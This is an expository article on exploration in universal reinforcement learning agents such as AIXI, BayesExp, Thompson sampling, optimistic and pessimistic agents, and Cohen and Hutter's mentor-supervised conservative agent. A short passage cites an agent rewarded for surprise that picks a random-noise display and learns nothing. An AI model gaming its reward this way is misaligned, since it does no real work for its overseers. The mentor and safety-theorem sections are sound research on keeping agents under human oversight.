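Genewein and colleagues also concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a predictor on it. This should help the cleaning robot if the data include robots that swept the edge unharmed. But a dogmatic hypothesis may be that only this robot will be punished, and no amount of data about other robots would refute that.

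### Adding exploration

Leike and Hutter suggest making the agent explore more than would be optimal under its beliefs. BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, does this in bursts. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes BayesExp as acting like AIXI until the amount it expects to learn by exploring exceeds a threshold. The agent then ignores rewards and gathers information for one "effective horizon", the time that covers nearly all of the discounted future (for example, 44 steps when γ = 0.9). The threshold falls over time. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal with any universal prior, provided its horizon doesn't grow too fast.

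An agent using Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, explores by drawing an environment at random according to its current weights, following the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then drawing again. Suppose the dogmatic robot has two hypotheses, the punishing environment with weight 99% and a harmless one, in which the edge is best, with weight 1%. It draws the harmless one after about 100 draws on average. If each draw lasts 44 steps, the robot leaves the middle after roughly 4,400 steps, and one unpunished sweep refutes the punishing hypothesis. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017) reports that the expected shortfall of such an agent approaches zero in every environment on its list, under any discounting with a finite total.

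Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal. If the policy is computable, so is an environment that gives reward 1 whenever the agent departs from the policy, and the policy always gets reward 0 there. They also proved that if the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, computable or not. The effective horizon then grows in proportion to the agent's age, so exploring for one horizon always takes up a sizeable share of its life so far.

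Randomness makes much stronger guarantees possible. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs an agent whose value approaches the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment, not just on average over time, provided its horizon stays bounded.

AIQI, the agent in Kim and Lee's 2026 result, uses no model of the environment but has a similar guarantee, to within any chosen distance ε of the optimum. The guarantee requires that AIQI's possible predictors include the correct one. This condition is demanding because AIQI's rewards depend on its actions, and hence on its prior over predictors. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device for answering such self-referential questions.

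They also proved that AIQI eventually comes within ε of the best value in any mixture of the environments for which this holds, and so approximates AIXI's own standard. This is true even for a mixture with a dogmatic prior, under which exploring always looks like a mistake, because the guarantee applies only in the long run. By then, AIQI has already tried the actions that looked bad, and either they did no harm or AIQI has no more value to lose.

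Reaching the long run can also take a very long time. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, Kim and Lee's proof requires AIQI to act at random in at most one step in a thousand. With two actions, it therefore takes the one it considers worse about once in 2,000 steps. If that action is going down, and AIQI has to go down three times in a row to discover the reward of 1, it does so by chance about once in eight billion steps.

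### The price of exploring

Random exploration would eventually destroy the cleaning robot. If it sweeps the edge once in 2,000 steps and falls on one sweep in ten, it can expect to fall after about 20,000 steps. It then counts as optimal, like any agent that is permanently trapped. Leike and colleagues conclude that in general an agent either gets caught in a trap or fails to be asymptotically optimal, because any trap might hide a large reward. Thompson sampling does keep the average reward lost per step close to zero in the long run if, as time passes, recovering from a mistake loses little enough reward. With a constant γ, a house with stairs doesn't meet this condition, and few environments do.

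Limiting exploration to an initial learning period doesn't solve the problem of a bad prior. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* pointed out that such a prior can include environments that the learning period cannot rule out and that cause disaster later. For example, under a dogmatic hypothesis, punishments might begin only at step one million. The commenter added that an agent with a good prior would explore well without being forced to.

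In the discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked why anyone should prefer asymptotic optimality to maximising expected reward under a prior. The reply was that almost every policy is optimal for some universal prior, so if we know only that an agent is Bayesian, we know little about how much it will explore or learn. The remedy favoured there was to give a Bayesian agent a "parent" to help it. Another remedy is to make the agent optimistic, so that it acts on the most favourable hypothesis the evidence still allows.

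In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) leave exploration to a mentor who occasionally takes over. The expected number of exploratory steps among the first T grows no faster than T^(2/3) log T, so their share of all steps becomes negligible. The performance guarantee still depends on the prior weight that the agent gives to the true environment.

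## Optimistic agents, which may accept both sides of a bet

A Bayesian agent stops exploring once it expects, given its prior, that further tests would reduce its reward. Sunehag and Hutter proposed in 2015 that an agent should instead hold several beliefs at once and act on whichever gives the highest expected reward. Such an agent explores longer, but it sometimes accepts both sides of the same bet. Their original axioms forbid this unless the bet is worth exactly nothing, so they loosened them.

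### The axioms of weak rationality

The looser axioms, known as weak rationality or rational optimism, mostly concern the bets that an agent rejects:

1. Disjoint completeness: the agent accepts or rejects every bet, and never does both.
2. Optimism: if the agent rejects x, it does not reject −x.
3. Closure of rejection: if the agent rejects x and y, it also rejects λx + γy for all positive numbers λ and γ.
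4. Sure losses: if every payoff in x is negative, the agent rejects x.

The second axiom keeps half of the old symmetry axiom. An agent that declines one side of a bet must still take the other, but an agent may now take both sides. Swapping acceptance and rejection throughout gives a pessimistic agent, which may decline both sides.

The main argument for dropping symmetry is that an agent may learn how a bet turns out only by taking it, and learning this early can raise its later earnings. Suppose someone offers the cleaning robot the bet (1, −1.2) on the gate every day for 100 days. The gate never moves, and the robot finds out whether it is shut only if it bets. If the robot gives the shut gate a probability of 0.5, one bet has an expected value of −0.1, so a strictly rational robot that looks one day ahead declines every time. But betting once and continuing only after a win has an expected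 value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 49.4 over the 100 days.

A strictly rational robot that planned all 100 days would also take the first bet. Sunehag and Hutter intend the looser axioms for agents that cannot plan as far ahead as their designers would like, such as a program that plans to the end of one game of Pac-Man even though it will play a thousand. Optimism is a crude substitute for planning further ahead, because how much the agent explores depends on how widely its beliefs differ, not on how many days remain to use what it learns.

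### A set of beliefs instead of one

For every agent that satisfies the four axioms, there is a set P of probability distributions such that the agent

- accepts x if p₁x₁ + … + pₘxₘ > 0 for at least one p in P;
- rejects x if p₁x₁ + … + pₘxₘ < 0 for every p in P.

The agent therefore accepts a bet if at least one of its beliefs gives the bet a positive expected value. If the highest expected value is exactly zero, the agent may accept or reject the bet, except that it always accepts the bet that pays nothing. That bet is its own opposite, so rejecting it would break the second axiom.

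The proof resembles the one for strict rationality. The rejected bets form a convex cone, and the second axiom prevents it from filling the whole space. Under strict rationality, the cone fills one side of a single flat boundary. For optimistic agents, it may be narrower, with many flat surfaces touching its sides. Each surface corresponds to a list of numbers p, and the fourth axiom ensures that none of these numbers is negative. The lists together form P, a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that jointly describe an uncertain belief.

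Sunehag and Hutter add that one can always cut P down to as many distributions as there are outcomes. With two outcomes this is true, at least if P includes its end points, because only the lowest and the highest probability for the first outcome matter. With three outcomes it is false. Picture each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one outcome. Let P be a disc centred on (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) whose edge passes through (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). These three points look like natural replacements for the whole disc, but the edge also passes through (1/6, 5/12, 5/12). Here is how the four beliefs value the bet (−4, 1, 1):

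| Belief | Expected value |
|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | −1.5 |
| (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | −0.25 |
| (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | −0.25 |
| (1/6, 5/12, 5/12) | about 0.17 |

An agent with the whole disc accepts the bet, and an agent with only the first three beliefs rejects it.

No other three beliefs would do better. If a bet is unfavourable under all three beliefs, it is also unfavourable under every weighted average of them, so the three have the same effect as the whole triangle they span. If this triangle leaves out part of the disc, the agent rejects some bet it should accept, and if the triangle extends outside the disc, the agent accepts some bet it should reject. *Rational Preference and Rationalizable Choice* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues, 2016) proves the general result that only one closed convex set of beliefs fits a given pattern of preferences of this kind.

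Sunehag and Hutter's later theorems assume a finite set of beliefs. The disc shows that this is a real restriction, but a mild one, because thirty beliefs spaced evenly around the disc's edge span a polygon whose boundary is always within about half a percent of the disc's radius from that edge.

### What it costs to accept both sides

Suppose the robot has two beliefs about the gate, one giving the shut gate a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6.

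| Bet | Value at 0.4 | Value at 0.6 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1.2) | −0.32 | 0.12 | accept |
| (−1.2, 1) | 0.12 | −0.32 | accept |
| Both together: (−0.2, −0.2) | −0.2 | −0.2 | reject |

Each of the first two bets has one belief in its favour, but together they lose 0.2 for certain.

The robot's preferences between bets also violate transitivity, so the money pump works on it. As before, x counts as at least as good as y if the robot would accept the difference x − y, or if x − y lies on the border of the acceptable bets. Let A be the bet (1, −1.2) and let C be (1.2, −1). A robot that holds C will give it away for nothing, because it accepts the difference (−1.2, 1). It will then accept A. It now holds a bet that pays 0.2 less than C whether the gate is open or shut, and it would pay a little to get C back.

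Sunehag and Hutter's agent avoids this circle when all the options are available at once. It gives each option the highest expected value any of its beliefs assigns, and takes the option with the highest value. C gets 0.32, A gets 0.12 and doing nothing gets 0, so the robot takes C. An option chosen this way is also at least as good as every other option in a direct comparison.

Ranking bets by a single number guarantees transitivity, but independence now fails. The bet (1, 0) is worth 0.6 to the robot, so it prefers this bet to a certain 0.55. Now let a fair coin decide whether the robot gets its choice or the bet (0, 1) instead. If it chose (1, 0), its average payoff over the coin toss is 0.5 whether the gate is shut or open, so the mixture is worth 0.5. If it chose the certain 0.55, the averages are 0.275 for a shut gate and 0.775 for an open one, which is worth 0.575 when the probability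 of a shut gate is 0.4, so the robot's preference reverses. The robot values (1, 0) and (0, 1) at 0.6 each, but under different beliefs, and no belief can raise the value of an equal mixture that averages 0.5 in both states. This robot prefers unknown odds, unlike the people in Ellsberg's experiment, who dislike them.

Economists arrived at the same acceptance rule separately. Lehrer and Teper (2011), in *Justifiable preferences*, characterised agents that prefer one option to another if at least one of their beliefs supports the preference. An older rule, from Truman Bewley, requires all the beliefs to agree. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, compare these two rules and study others between them. Adding the ranking by highest value gives the following picture:

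| Rule for preferring x to y | Complete | Transitive | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One belief, higher expected value | yes | yes | yes |
| All beliefs favour x | no | yes | yes |
| At least one belief favours x | yes | no | yes |
| x has the higher value under its own most favourable belief | yes | yes | no |

An agent with two or more different beliefs must lack at least one of the three properties in this table, because all three, combined with continuity and a preference for higher payoffs, imply a single belief.

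Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues think that losing transitivity is tolerable if we separate an agent's judgements from its choices. They borrow an example from the economist David Kreps, in which a consumer judges 4 cans of beer and 11 bottles of wine better than 3 cans and 10 bottles, but cannot compare either with 20 cans and 6 bottles. Her judgements are transitive but incomplete. When she has to choose between options she cannot compare, she may choose either. She may therefore swap 4 cans and 11 bottles for 20 and 6, then swap those for 3 and 10, which leaves her with one fewer can and one fewer bottle than she started with. This explains how a sensible person could make circular choices, but someone who notices them can still exploit her.

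### Bets taken one at a time

Sunehag and Hutter reply, as mentioned earlier, that an agent making a sequence of decisions does not take several bets at the same time. This answer works for the two bets on the gate, even if the first is still open when the second is offered. A robot that counts the pending payoff of the first bet values taking the second at −0.2 and declining it at 0.12, so it declines.

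The reply does not work in general, because the robot picks its most favourable belief afresh at every step. Suppose it owns a ticket that pays 1 if the gate is shut and a fair coin lands heads, or if the gate is open and the coin lands tails. Before the toss, the ticket is worth 0.5 under both beliefs, so the robot sells it for 0.51. If the coin lands heads, the ticket now pays only if the gate is shut, and is worth 0.6 under one belief. If it lands tails, the ticket pays only if the gate is open, and is worth 0.6 under the other. Either way, the robot buys the ticket back for 0.59 and is 0.08 poorer, even though it made one trade at a time and had a perfect memory. A robot with a single probability p for the shut gate would never buy in both cases, because p and 1 − p cannot both exceed 0.59.

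Taking bets one at a time therefore reduces the losses from optimism but does not eliminate them. How much the remaining losses matter depends on whether the environment offers such bets and on what the agent gains from being optimistic.

### One optimistic prior, or several

The 2015 paper illustrates the gain with a row of six positions. The agent starts at the left end and can move left or right. The reward per step is 0 at the left end and −1 at each of the four middle positions. At the right end, it is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other.

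With γ = 0.9, walking to the right end and staying there is worth about 3.12 in the good environment. In the bad one, the agent discovers its mistake on arrival and walks back, which is worth about −6.13. The two environments are equally simple, so an agent that weights environments by simplicity gives them about equal weight. The trip is then worth about −1.5, so the agent stays at the left end forever. It would make the trip only if γ were above about 0.93.

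One remedy is to keep a single prior and add a third environment, in which the right end gives a very large reward. If this reward is 100 and the environment has a weight of 1%, the trip is worth about 5, so the agent makes it. A second remedy is to treat the two original environments as separate beliefs and act on the more favorable one, under which the agent expects 3.12. In both cases, an agent that finds −1 at the right end walks back and never goes there again.

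Sunehag and Hutter proved a convergence theorem for each remedy. The theorem for a single prior ξ covers AIXI in the general sense of the name and has two conditions. First, ξ must dominate the true environment μ, giving every event at least some fixed fraction of its true probability. Second, ξ must be optimistic: from some time on, the best value attainable under ξ must be at least the best value attainable in μ. The value of the agent's policy π then approaches the optimum with probability 1. The proof is a short chain, where V* stands for the best attainable value:

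V(π, μ, h) ≈ V(π, ξ, h) = V*(ξ, h) ≥ V*(μ, h)

The first step uses a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. Given dominance, the agent's predictions about the results of its own behaviour become accurate. The second step holds because the agent follows the best policy under ξ, and the third is the optimism condition.

Dominance alone is not enough, because a dogmatic prior meets the first condition but fails the second.

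The theorem for several priors requires every prior to dominate μ, but only one has to be optimistic at any given time, and which one can change. This makes the proof harder, because the agent may act on a different prior at each step. Sunehag and Hutter therefore construct an imaginary environment that always behaves as predicted by the prior the agent is currently acting on. They show that the agent's policy has at least as high a value there as any policy has under any single prior. Once all the priors make the same predictions about the results of the agent's behaviour, the imaginary environment is close to the true one.

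In this way, one can give AIXI several reference machines instead of one, perhaps based on C, Haskell and the lambda calculus. Sunehag and Hutter present this in *Optimistic AIXI* as a way to make the choice of machine less arbitrary and to keep AIXI from giving up exploration too early. A dogmatic prior in the set then does no lasting harm, as long as some other prior is optimistic whenever it matters.

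However, no finite set of universal priors can be optimistic in every computable environment. If one were, the agent would approach the optimum in all of them by the theorem, but Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy does so under geometric discounting. Optimism over several priors makes the agent explore for longer, which may be long enough to succeed, but it cannot guarantee success in every environment.

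### Finite lists of environments

The guarantees are much stronger if the agent has a finite list of environments that includes the true one, and none of them involves chance. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, gave a simple procedure for this case:

1. Among the environments that fit everything observed so far, pick the one with the highest attainable value.
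2. Follow the best policy for that environment.
3. When an observation contradicts the environment, strike it off the list and return to step 1.

After some finite time, this agent acts exactly optimally at every step. The list of environments is finite, so observations can contradict only finitely many, and the agent eventually settles on one that is never contradicted. This environment may still be false about actions the agent doesn't take, but it correctly predicts the rewards the agent actually gets. The agent chose it because its predicted reward was at least as high as any policy could earn in the true environment, so the agent earns at least that much.

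The proof relies on the time consistency of geometric discounting, which ensures that the most promising environment remains the most promising until something contradicts it. The agent that never leaves the left end of the row shows that Bayesian agents have no such guarantee, even on a finite list with positive weights.

The same argument limits the number of errors. Count a step as an error if the agent's value falls more than ε short of the best attainable. With N environments on the list, the number of errors is at most

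(N − 1) × ln(1 / (ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and ten environments, the bound is 9 × 4.605 / 0.1, or about 414 steps. The highest possible value is 10, so the tolerance is 1% of it. Rewards more than 44 steps ahead add up to less than 0.1. If the next 44 steps don't contradict the agent's favourite environment, the agent gets within 0.1 of the value it expected, which doesn't count as an error. Errors can occur only in the 44 steps before a contradiction, and there are at most nine contradictions. The formula uses about 46 steps in place of 44.

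The bound limits the number of errors but not when they happen. An environment that differs from the others only after a million steps can cause the agent to make errors that late.

In general, the number of errors has to grow in proportion to the number of environments. Hutter's earlier paper *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* contains a simple example in which only one of many actions is correct. An agent can only try them one by one, so in the worst case it tries every wrong action before the right one.

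### Laws

An agent might realistically meet so many environments that a bound proportional to their number would be useless. Sunehag and Hutter therefore build environments out of "laws". An observation consists of several features, and a law predicts only some of them from the history and the latest action. A set of laws defines an environment if together they predict every feature and never contradict each other.

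One contradiction refutes a law and every environment that contains it. The bound now uses the number of laws minus the smallest number needed to define an environment, in place of N − 1. Suppose an observation consists of 20 lights, each permanently on or permanently off. There are 2²⁰ possible environments, about a million, but only 40 laws, two for each light. Each environment is defined by 20 laws, one for each light. With the same γ and ε as before, the bound falls from about 48 million errors to about 920.

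The agent could settle this example by looking at the lights once, so the numbers only illustrate the counting. The idea is more useful when each observation reveals only a little. When the next observation depends only on the current state and action, an agent can already use one observed transition to rule out every environment that predicts a different one. Laws extend this advantage to environments that depend on the whole history. But someone has to find a short set of laws that includes the true ones, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find one.

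### Chance and endless lists

An environment that involves chance may never contradict the observations outright, so the agent needs another test. Sunehag and Hutter's test drops an environment when the probability it gives to the history falls below a fraction z of the highest probability given by any environment on the list. An unlucky run could eliminate the true environment, but the chance of this is at most z(N − 1). With ten environments and z = 0.001, the agent therefore has at least a 99.1% chance of eventually getting and staying within any chosen distance of the optimum. A smaller z makes the test less likely to eliminate the true environment, but false environments that promise high reward can stay on the list longer.

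When the list of environments is infinite, the agent starts with a few and adds more at a limited rate. If the environments are deterministic and the agent adds them slowly enough, the fraction of time it spends making errors tends to zero. This property is called weak asymptotic optimality, and AIXI lacks it. Adding environments more slowly means fewer errors in the long run but a longer wait before the agent considers the true environment. Sunehag and Hutter proved the result for an agent that cares only about the next reward and explained how to extend the proof to longer horizons. They left the question open for environments that involve chance.

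### Agents that explore for the sake of exploring

BayesExp achieves similar guarantees through separate exploration phases, as does MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning), which Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag introduced in 2013. But Sunehag and Hutter call both agents irrational, even by the looser axioms.

In one example, an agent chooses between an option worth between 0 and 0.3 and one worth between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent in a phase of pure exploration takes the first because it is more uncertain. But the first option is worth at least 0.4 less than the second, so choosing it means accepting a sure loss, which the fourth axiom forbids. An optimist would take the second option, but would pass it up for one worth between 0.2 and 0.85, because that option might be better. If all values in each range are equally likely, a strictly rational agent would not make that switch, since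 the average would fall from 0.75 to 0.525.

An optimist thus investigates whether an option is as good as it might be, and ignores whether a poor option is bad or very bad. Sunehag and Hutter suggest keeping MERL's test for eliminating environments and replacing its exploration phases with optimistic choices. They show that, for an agent that cares only about the next reward, this keeps the number of errors within the same bound, apart from logarithmic factors. They conjecture the same for more patient agents.

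The charge of irrationality is fair only if the ranges include everything the agent could later gain from what it learns. An agent that plans less far ahead than its designer would like leaves out some of these gains, and such agents are the reason for loosening the axioms. Separate exploration can also succeed in every computable environment, which optimism over finitely many priors cannot do. Inq, the agent that Cohen and colleagues constructed in 2019, does so for bounded horizons by being more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

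Rewarding exploration directly also has risks. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At the start, an agent makes a permanent choice between finding out whether the alarm will ever ring and switching on a display of random digits and colours. An agent rewarded for surprising observations chooses the display, which keeps surprising it even though it learns nothing. Rewarding the total information gained about which environment is the true one avoids this mistake if the list of environments is finite and the agent doesn't discount future rewards.

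### Heaven and hell

None of these bounds protects an agent from a mistake it cannot undo. Hutter's example in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* has two environments and two actions. In one environment, the first action leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 at every later step, and the second leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. In the other environment, the actions are swapped. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence, so every deterministic policy ends up in hell in one of the two environments, and an agent that tosses a coin ends up there half the time.

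With γ = 0.9, an optimist that chooses wrongly loses the entire value of 10. Yet this is only one error, because a permanently trapped agent counts as optimal. Hutter considered it fairer to count one wrong decision than all the lost reward, since the agent could not have known better. Someone who has to live with the consequences will still care about the lost reward, even if this may be a fair way to judge the agent. Sunehag and Hutter make the same point about their own bounds, noting that an agent can behave perfectly from then on by destroying itself.

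Optimism can also lead an agent into a trap that a more cautious one would avoid. Suppose one of the robot's hypotheses is that the gate is shut, so the robot cannot fall. Under this hypothesis, sweeping the edge is worth 10 and sweeping the middle of the room is worth 5, so the robot goes to the edge. Only a fall can refute the hypothesis outright, and by then the robot is in the trap. Making the penalty for a fall a thousand times larger does not change the robot's choice, because it cannot fall under the hypothesis it acts on.

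The bounds are most meaningful in environments where the best attainable value is the same after every history, so that the agent can always recover. In other environments, the exploration needed to guarantee success can be dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent whose value approaches the optimum in every computable environment will, with probability 1, eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its destruction, unless the environment lets it approach the maximum reward forever. This happens because the agent has to keep trying everything. The theorem doesn't apply to an optimistic agent with a finite list of environments, because that agent stops experimenting once no environment on the list would give it more than it is already getting.

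For dangerous environments, Sunehag and Hutter suggest an agent that first rules out, as a pessimist, every action that leads to disaster in any environment on its list, and then chooses optimistically among the rest. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) develops a related rule, under which one option is better than another only if it is better in both the worst case and the best case. That rule leaves many pairs of options unranked. The two-stage agent always reaches a decision, but ruling out risky actions may also remove the best one. In the heaven and hell example, the pessimistic stage rules out both actions, and the agent has to consider them both again.

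## Pessimistic agents and guarantees against disaster

An optimistic robot with several beliefs about the gate goes to the edge if any of them makes the trip look worthwhile. A pessimistic robot goes only if all of them do. Swapping acceptance and rejection in the axioms of weak rationality, as Sunehag and Hutter suggest, would by itself make the agent accept sure losses, so the sign in the fourth axiom has to change too. The agent still accepts or rejects every bet and never does both. The other three axioms become:

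1. Pessimism: if the agent accepts x, it does not accept −x.
2. Closure of acceptance: if the agent accepts x and y, it also accepts λx + γy for all positive numbers λ and γ.
3. Sure profits: if every payoff in x is positive, the agent accepts x.

For every such agent there is a set P of probability distributions such that the agent

- accepts x if p₁x₁ + … + pₘxₘ > 0 for every p in P;
- rejects x if p₁x₁ + … + pₘxₘ < 0 for at least one p in P.

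The result for pessimists follows from the one for optimists. For any pessimist, we can define a second agent that rejects a bet exactly when the pessimist accepts the opposite bet. This second agent satisfies the optimism axioms, so a set of beliefs describes it, and the same set describes the pessimist.

A pessimist accepts a bet only if the bet has no negative expected value under any of the pessimist's beliefs, so the bets it accepts can never add up to a sure loss. But it may refuse two bets that together guarantee a gain.

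### Three agents at the edge

Suppose the stairs are so close to the dusty edge that, if the gate is open, the robot earns 1 for its first sweep there and then falls. With γ = 0.9, always sweeping the edge is worth 10 if the gate is shut and 1 if it is open. Always sweeping the middle is worth 5 either way. The optimist and the pessimist both have a set of beliefs in which the probability that the gate is shut ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, while a strictly rational robot has the single probability 0.5. If the gate is shut with probability p, always sweeping the edge is worth 1 + 9p.

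| Robot | Value it gives the edge | Choice | Earns if shut | Earns if open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 6.4 | edge | 10 | 1 |
| Strict maximiser | 5.5 | edge | 10 | 1 |
| Pessimist | 3.7 | middle | 5 | 5 |

With the middle worth 5, the pessimist is the only agent that cannot fall, but it never finds out whether the gate is shut. If the middle were worth 6, only the optimist would go to the edge, and at 3.5 all three agents would.

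### Ellsberg's urn and maxmin expected utility

Economists became interested in pessimistic agents because of choices like those between Ellsberg's two urns. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people deliberately depart from Savage's axioms. In another of his examples, a single urn holds 30 black balls and 60 others, which are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the bets pay as follows:

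| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first requires black to be more likely than red and the second requires the opposite. Bets 3 and 4 are bets 1 and 2 with an added payoff of 10 on yellow, which should make no difference under the sure-thing principle. The last column, calculated with a probability of 1/3 for black and any probability from 0 to 2/3 for red, explains both choices.

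In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) found axioms for ranking options by their lowest expected utility. They keep completeness, transitivity and continuity, and require that an option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. They weaken the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom, which requires that mixing the same third option into both sides leaves a preference unchanged. They impose this only when the third option is constant, meaning that it offers the same prospects in every state. A payoff on yellow alone is not constant, so the axioms allow the Ellsberg choices.

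They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. A bet on red and a bet on yellow each have a lowest expected payoff of 0. Choosing between them with a fair coin hedges one bet against the other. The average payoff is then 5 whether the ball is red or yellow, so the mixture is worth 3.33.

Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed convex set C of probability distributions such that the agent ranks each option f by

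the minimum over p in C of E_p[u(f)]

The set C is unique unless the agent is indifferent between everything. The proof first derives the utility function u from choices between lotteries with known probabilities. Each option then has a sure equivalent, a fixed utility that is just as good. The weakened independence axiom implies that adding a constant to an option's payoffs adds the same constant to its sure equivalent. Uncertainty aversion ensures that the sure equivalent of a sum is at least the sum of the sure equivalents. For each option, a separating hyperplane then gives a probability distribution under which that option's expected utility equals its sure equivalent, and no other option's expected utility is below its own sure equivalent. C is built from these distributions. For some sets C, the minimum expected utility over C is also a Choquet integral, a kind of average whose weights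 need not be additive.

The pessimist in the mirrored axioms fits this theory if rewards are utilities. The most it would pay for a bet is the bet's lowest expected value, so ranking bets by these prices gives maxmin expected utility. If it instead compares two bets by valuing their difference, it follows Bewley's rule. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines both rules. It calls a preference "objectively rational" if every belief in the set supports it, and "subjectively rational" if the preferred option has the higher minimum expected utility.

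Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, consider the Ellsberg choices a mistake. In ordinary life, whoever offers a bet may have rigged it, and people apply this sensible suspicion even to an urn that nobody can rig. On this account, pessimism is reasonable for an agent with opponents, but not in general.

### An agent that asks before doing something new

The axioms guarantee that a set of beliefs exists but do not determine what is in it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build the set from a Bayesian agent's current weights. Their agent also has a mentor, such as a human, who can act in its place. At each step, the agent

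1. takes environments in order of weight, heaviest first, until their total weight exceeds a fixed fraction β;
2. finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over these environments;
3. draws an environment and a model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would earn if both were correct;
4. lets the mentor act if that figure exceeds the worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, and otherwise follows its own policy.

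If the weights are 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%, the agent considers two environments at β = 0.8, three at β = 0.95 and all four at β = 0.98.

The safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet, such as the robot breaking a window. Let μ be the true environment. Let μ_E be an environment that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The agent's list contains every environment that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory. If checking for E is easy enough, μ_E is on the list as well. Over the agent's whole lifetime,

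Pr(the agent itself causes E for the first time) ≤ (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of μ_E.

Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. The chance that the weight of the true environment, μ, ever drops to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E therefore probably stays in the set, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another action or, if every action has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor.

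The environment μ_E punishes one kind of departure forever, just like the environment behind a dogmatic prior. Here such threats are useful because the list contains one against every event that is easy enough to recognise, so the designer doesn't have to define the disaster or even think of it.

β may have to be very close to 1. Suppose μ starts with a weight of one in a million and μ_E with a thousandth of that. Keeping the probability below 1% then requires 1 − β to be about 10⁻¹¹. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the agent starts with better-informed weights. If this raises the weight of μ to one half, 1 − β can be as large as 5 × 10⁻⁶. But as long as E has not happened, μ_E still has a thousandth of the weight of μ, however long the mentor acts.

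### What the mentor contributes

Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of asking the mentor approaches zero. They assume that the agent's lists include the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that the rewards the agent observes stay above some positive minimum. The result does not bound how long this takes.

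If the mentor could keep earning more than the agent, the agent would keep asking and would see where the mentor's actions lead. The environments in the agent's set would come to give the same results for those actions. The worst-case value of those actions would then rise to their true value, and the agent would take them itself.

This result holds for every β between 0 and 1, so it depends on the mentor rather than on pessimism. Without a mentor, the pessimistic agent in the earlier example sweeps the middle forever. The safety theorem does depend on pessimism. It also needs a mentor to act when every action has a worst-case value of zero, but the mentor need not be skilful, and the theorem places no limit on what the mentor does.

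One of Cohen and Hutter's examples shows how much this exception matters. A mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns 0.5. Whatever β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so it outperforms the mentor. Let E be the event that an observer becomes 99% sure that the choices slightly favour heads. A mentor acting alone would probably never cause E, but E is certain to happen with the agent.

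Together with the safety theorem, this implies that for β close to 1, the mentor very probably makes the choice that takes the count across the threshold, after the agent's earlier choices have brought it close. A designer therefore has to trust the mentor in situations that the agent creates, including ones the mentor would not have reached alone. This is less of a concern with actions that the mentor would not take in any situation. If such actions are easy enough to recognise, the probability that the agent ever takes one goes to zero as β approaches 1.

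### Too cautious to be useful?

The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones. A sufficiently pessimistic robot that has never seen anyone pull a fire alarm won't pull one during a fire, though it may let its mentor do so. Under a prior that favours short programs, the robot most reliably avoids events with short descriptions. It may therefore avoid a harmless new event that is easy to describe, yet cause a disaster that is hard to describe.

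Cohen acknowledges in a blog post, also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, that he does not know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to be safe. It might never become much better than a human. Delayed harm is also a problem. Taking an action that will probably cause E later is itself an event, but recognising that event may need more computation than the limits allow.

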